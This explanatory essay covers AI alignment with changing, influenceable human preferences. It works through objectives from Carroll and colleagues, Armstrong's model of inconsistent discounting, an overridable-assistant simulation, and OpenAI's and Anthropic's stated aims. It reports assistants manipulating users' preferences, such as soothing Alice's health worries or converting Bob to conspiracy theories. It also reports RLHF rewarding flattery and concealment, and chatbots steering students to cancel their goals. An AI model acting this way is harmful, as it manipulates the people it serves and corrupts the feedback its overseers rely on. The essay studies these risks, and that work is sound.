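Suppose 60 of 100 students favour the full solution over a hint, and the developer trains on their labels, counting each equally. The chatbot then writes mostly solutions, the students get used to them, and next term 80 of 100 favour the solution. If the developer had instead given the hint labels enough extra weight to make the chatbot write mostly hints, the students might have got used to hints, and 80 of 100 might have favoured the hint. Either way, the new labels appear to confirm the developer's choice.

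### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she will then eat fast food without guilt and be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

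The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both the outside world and θ:

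T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action).

Including θ lets a program predict how a person's preferences will change, but it doesn't settle which preferences the program should serve, because the same event has a different score under each θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They say a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

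### Two students and four objectives

Suppose a chatbot tutors two students for ten weeks. Each week it gives hints, gives full solutions or does nothing. Both students rate a week in which it does nothing at 0, and such a week doesn't change their preferences.

The keen student wants to learn, so she rates a week of hints at 1 and a week of solutions at −2. But a week of solutions makes her care only about finishing. She then rates solutions at 3 and hints at −2, until a week of hints makes her want to learn again.

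The reluctant student's ratings are the same numbers with hints and solutions swapped. He starts out wanting only to finish, and rates solutions at 1 and hints at −2. A week of hints gets him interested in the subject, and he then rates hints at 3 and solutions at −2.

The table shows the ten-week totals under four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Whose ratings count | Total if the chatbot leaves the preference alone | Total if it changes the preference | What the keen student gets | What the reluctant student gets |
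|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self | 10 | −20 | Hints | Solutions |
| The current self, week by week | 10 | 25 | Solutions | Hints |
| The final self | 10 | 30 | Solutions | Hints |
| Every possible self | 10 for the original self, −20 for the changed one | −20 for the original self, 30 for the changed one | No help | No help |

Serving the initial self protects the keen student but keeps the reluctant student from developing an interest he would be glad to have. Serving the current or final self helps him but turns her into someone who only wants to finish. Because the numbers are the same for both students, no rule based only on the numbers can give hints to both. Carroll and colleagues make this point by giving one of their own examples a different story, which makes the same influence seem desirable.

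The chatbot's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Under the current-self objective, changing the keen student's preference scores 3 points less than giving her hints in the first week, and 2 points more in each later week. The chatbot therefore changes her preference only if it plans at least three weeks ahead. Under the final-self objective, changing her preference is worthwhile even over a single week, because she rates that week of solutions after her preference has changed.

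Planning over a short period doesn't always prevent harmful influence, though. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then selects an allowed policy for which every allowed alternative that is better for one self is worse for another.

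For the two students, even a mixture fails. The original self needs at least two weeks of the help they first liked for each week of the other kind, and the changed self accepts at most one and a half. If the changed self rated the first kind of help at −1 instead of −2, both selves would accept seven weeks of the first kind and three of the second. So this objective permits influence only when the selves don't disagree too strongly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that without some standard for judging changes in preference, such caution makes alignment trivial, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad.

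### Problems with serving the initial self

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences should encourage him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

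The objective also depends on when the developer measures the initial preferences. In another of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates this at −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. If the developer learns Bob's preferences after his conversion, the system will keep showing him conspiracies, and will convert him again if he loses interest. Asking Bob every few months may not help, since he will say he likes what he sees.

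Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to account for preference changes that would have happened without the system. A developer could rate each week by the preferences the person would have had that week if the system had done nothing, or forbid the system from altering how preferences develop. Either approach would stop the reluctant student from becoming interested, because his preferences don't change without the chatbot.

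Giving more weight to labels that fit a person's long-run goals is an example of what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, in which the developer picks one reward function as the correct one. They see nothing wrong with this if the developer picks well, but the choice is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the formalism. Privileged reward also doesn't rule out Derek's problem, since a chatbot that pursues a student's goal of learning might drill them so hard that they come to hate the subject.

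### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose among these objectives when they choose a training method, often without noticing. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning add up clicks and other engagement as they occur, which comes closest to serving the current self. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains a system against it over long conversations comes closest to serving the initial self. For example, a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while the client still believes in an unhealthy way of thinking may keep encouraging it when the client would otherwise have begun to question it.

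Standard RLHF for language models resembles the final-self objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to affect them. Without special measures, training can reward an answer for persuading the rater by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this account. RLHF also resembles a one-step objective, since it usually scores one answer at a time.

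These matches depend on simplifications, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and one training method can resemble several objectives. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that failure is common. The researchers also assume that the developer knows every reward function and how each one changes, which nobody does in practice. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains hard even with full knowledge.

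"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and concludes that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only permitted policy. The paper suggests that a straightforward solution may not exist, but it expresses cautious optimism because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

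Personalization can make the choice of objective harder to see. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant targets the preferences it currently infers, so it doesn't account for changes in the user or society.

### A long-term and a short-term reward

Preferences can also conflict over time without any influence from outside. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person who receives two kinds of reward and discounts each exponentially, but at different rates. On any day, the person maximises

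Σ (γ_L^τ × L_τ + γ_S^τ × S_τ),

where L_τ and S_τ are the long-term and short-term rewards τ days ahead, and γ_S is smaller than γ_L. Short-term rewards therefore matter only when they are near.

Suppose γ_L is 0.9 and γ_S is 0.5. On the evening before a deadline, a hint gives the student a long-term reward of 3 and a full solution gives a short-term reward of 4, so the student takes the solution. Two days earlier, the hint was worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 and the solution 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the student planned to take the hint. Either discount rate alone would have produced consistent choices, but the student's preference reverses because they add the two discounted rewards together and restart the discounting from full weight each day.

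Armstrong considers three ways for an AI system to turn this person's preferences into a consistent set. The most obvious is to freeze them by keeping today's weights for every future date. The student would then take the hint when the evening came. But a short-term reward ten days ahead has a weight of about 0.001, compared with 0.35 for a long-term one. The system would soon ignore food, parties and every other short-term pleasure, which would almost entirely remove one of the person's two sources of reward.

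Giving both rewards the same discount rate has the opposite effect. At a shared rate of 0.9, the solution beats the hint by 4 to 3 however far away the deadline is, so the student would no longer even plan to learn. The short-term reward has much more influence over long-term plans than before.

The remaining option starts from how people see their own lives. Someone might regard their short-term pleasures as sins to eliminate, indulgences to cut back slightly, or quirks that are part of who they are. The system would look at how the person typically lives and design a new reward function that keeps the share of pleasures about the same or slightly lower, but obtains them more efficiently. If a student takes the full solution on three evenings out of ten, the system might keep the number at three but move them to the evenings when sleep matters most.

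Armstrong finds none of the obvious approaches ideal. In a reply to the essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing preferences is correct by definition, since a person who designs an agent now would rationally give it the preferences they have now. This explains why a person might choose to freeze their preferences, but the result depends on when they do it. A student who freezes them on Sunday commits to taking the hint on Thursday, while one who waits until Thursday evening takes the solution first. Kosoy's reply does not specify which moment a developer should use.

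Basing the objective on how people live avoids having to choose which moment's preferences to use, but it means using past behaviour as a guide to what the person accepts. That would be a mistake for the smoker who wants to quit, unless she could tell the system that she wants to eliminate the habit.

### An assistant that the person can overrule

An assistant could pursue a goal the person has given it and let them overrule it, instead of merging their preferences. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) simulates this on a variant of the restaurant map that Evans and colleagues used. A person asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and the person discounts hyperbolically, so by the time they reach the shop they would rather stop there.

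At every step the car proposes a move, and the person either allows it or takes control. Taking control has a cost, c, which represents the effort of doing the task oneself. The person overrides the car when

value of their own best move − value of the car's move > c,

where both values are as the person sees them at that moment. The car starts out knowing neither c nor how steeply the person discounts, and learns about both from what the person overrides. The table shows what happened when the simulated person discounted steeply.

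| Cost of overriding | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The person overrides the car whenever they disagree, and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The person accepts a detour that avoids the shop and takes two steps longer |
| About 0.4 or more | The person lets the car take the direct route past the shop |

In the middle case, the car first tried the direct route, and the person took control. It then learned to turn off before the shop came close enough to tempt them. By the override rule, the results imply that rejecting the detour seemed worth about 0.2 to the person, and stopping at the shop about 0.4. The car can help only if it finds a route that the person doesn't think is worth the effort of rejecting. If overriding took no effort, the person would reject any move they disliked even slightly, and predicting their behaviour well wouldn't help the car.

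The same effort would also discourage the person from overriding a bad plan. The researchers gave the car the right ranking of restaurants and judged the trips without discounting, so the car was correct by assumption. In another of their simulations, the assistant had a wrong model of its environment and the person had the right one. Overriding took little effort, set at 0.05, and the assistant quickly learned from the person's corrections to do about as well as the person. Easy overrides are therefore valuable when the assistant may be wrong, but they also let the person give in to temptation.

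Neither simulation involved real people. The simulated person saw each move without knowing the car's whole plan, and assumed that the car would agree with them from the next step on. A real passenger who worked out that the car was avoiding doughnut shops might find the detour more annoying than two extra steps. The developer could avoid the surprise by having the car explain the detour, but the explanation might remind the passenger of doughnuts.

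### Leaving the decision with the person

The person could also decide in advance how hard the assistant should be to overrule. A student might turn on the hints-only setting and choose how much of a nuisance it will be to cancel. For the present-biased student with a β of 0.5, the solution looks worth 4 and the hint 3 on the evening before the deadline, so a nuisance worth 1.5 is enough to stop them from cancelling. If the student falls ill and the solution becomes worth 10, it looks better than the hint by 7, and they can cancel while losing only 1.5. However, a very strong temptation could also outweigh the nuisance, just as illness does.

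Stated goals also provide information that was missing from the numbers for the keen and reluctant students. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't directly express what a person thinks about being influenced, but a user could tell the system. The reluctant student might ask the chatbot to get him interested in maths, and Alice might ask her assistant never to talk her out of her diet.

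People used Allcott and colleagues' free screen-time limits to cut back on social media, whereas the gym contracts with an $80 penalty left people worse off on average. This favours settings that people can override with some time or effort but no financial penalty.

One such setting is a delay before a cancellation takes effect, which makes the tempting benefit less immediate. If the solution would still be useful the next morning, the student values it the evening before at 2 instead of 4, while the hint stays at 3, so the student has no reason to cancel. The experiment that Imai and colleagues cite suggests that a wait of a few hours may be enough. But if the homework is due before the delay ends, the delay amounts to a refusal. A delay also helps distinguish temptation from a change of mind. The medical student who has given up on surgery will still want to cancel her goal tomorrow, and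 waiting a day does her little harm.

When a request conflicts with the student's goal, the chatbot could show the two side by side and ask which to follow, with no arrangement in advance. The closest evidence is Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment, in which people who saw such a conflict often changed their choices, though a tired student may do so less often. A question is probably better for a single request because it takes little time, but a setting with a delay is more promising for a temptation that returns before every deadline, since the student decides once, when no deadline is near.

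All these methods can fail if training rewards the chatbot for the decision the person makes. A chatbot that gets higher ratings for full solutions could learn to word its question so that students choose them, or to persuade students to cancel the hints-only setting. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing the question's wording and not basing the reward on whether the student keeps the goal. The chatbot would still get higher ratings for its answers after whichever choice makes students happier that evening.

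### What developers say they aim for

Two leading developers have published documents describing how they want their chatbots to treat users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. If Alice gave both of her instructions in one conversation, the assistant would therefore normally follow her later request for fast food. The assistant may set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, but a change of mind isn't obviously a mistake.

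The ranking does let Alice bind herself. She could use a diet app whose developer has instructed the model to refuse fast-food orders, and her later request wouldn't override that instruction. But the ranking would also let a school impose a hints-only rule on students who never asked for one.

OpenAI justifies its approach mainly on the grounds of autonomy. The *Model Spec* aims to let users adapt the assistant to their needs as far as is safe, and it makes many of its rules easy to override to avoid paternalism. It also rules out using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason for having models follow a chain of command. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier version, says that models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, but should try to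 understand users' goals and give critical feedback.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgment than on a ranking of instructions. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to give "appropriate weight" to their long-term flourishing. Anthropic warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

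The constitution accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". In its example, which is close to the student's case, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic admits that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult, because their wellbeing and autonomy can conflict.

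Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the documents are evidence of aims rather than results. The phrase "appropriate weight" also leaves open what Claude should do in a hard case, such as when a student who asked for hints says at midnight that tonight is an exception. OpenAI's rule about later instructions does give an answer, but it's the same answer for a student who has changed their mind and one who is giving in to temptation. And a policy on how a chatbot should behave doesn't settle how the developer should weight two conflicting labels from the same person.

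The standard of what a person would endorse on reflection also has the problem that Alice illustrates. After a year with an assistant that soothed her worries, she might reflect carefully and endorse her reliance on it. A developer could ask new users which kinds of reliance they would accept, ask them again a year later, and compare any change in their answers with the change in a similar group who hadn't used the assistant. The developer could then estimate how much the assistant had changed people's answers, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was more like the keen student's or the reluctant student's.
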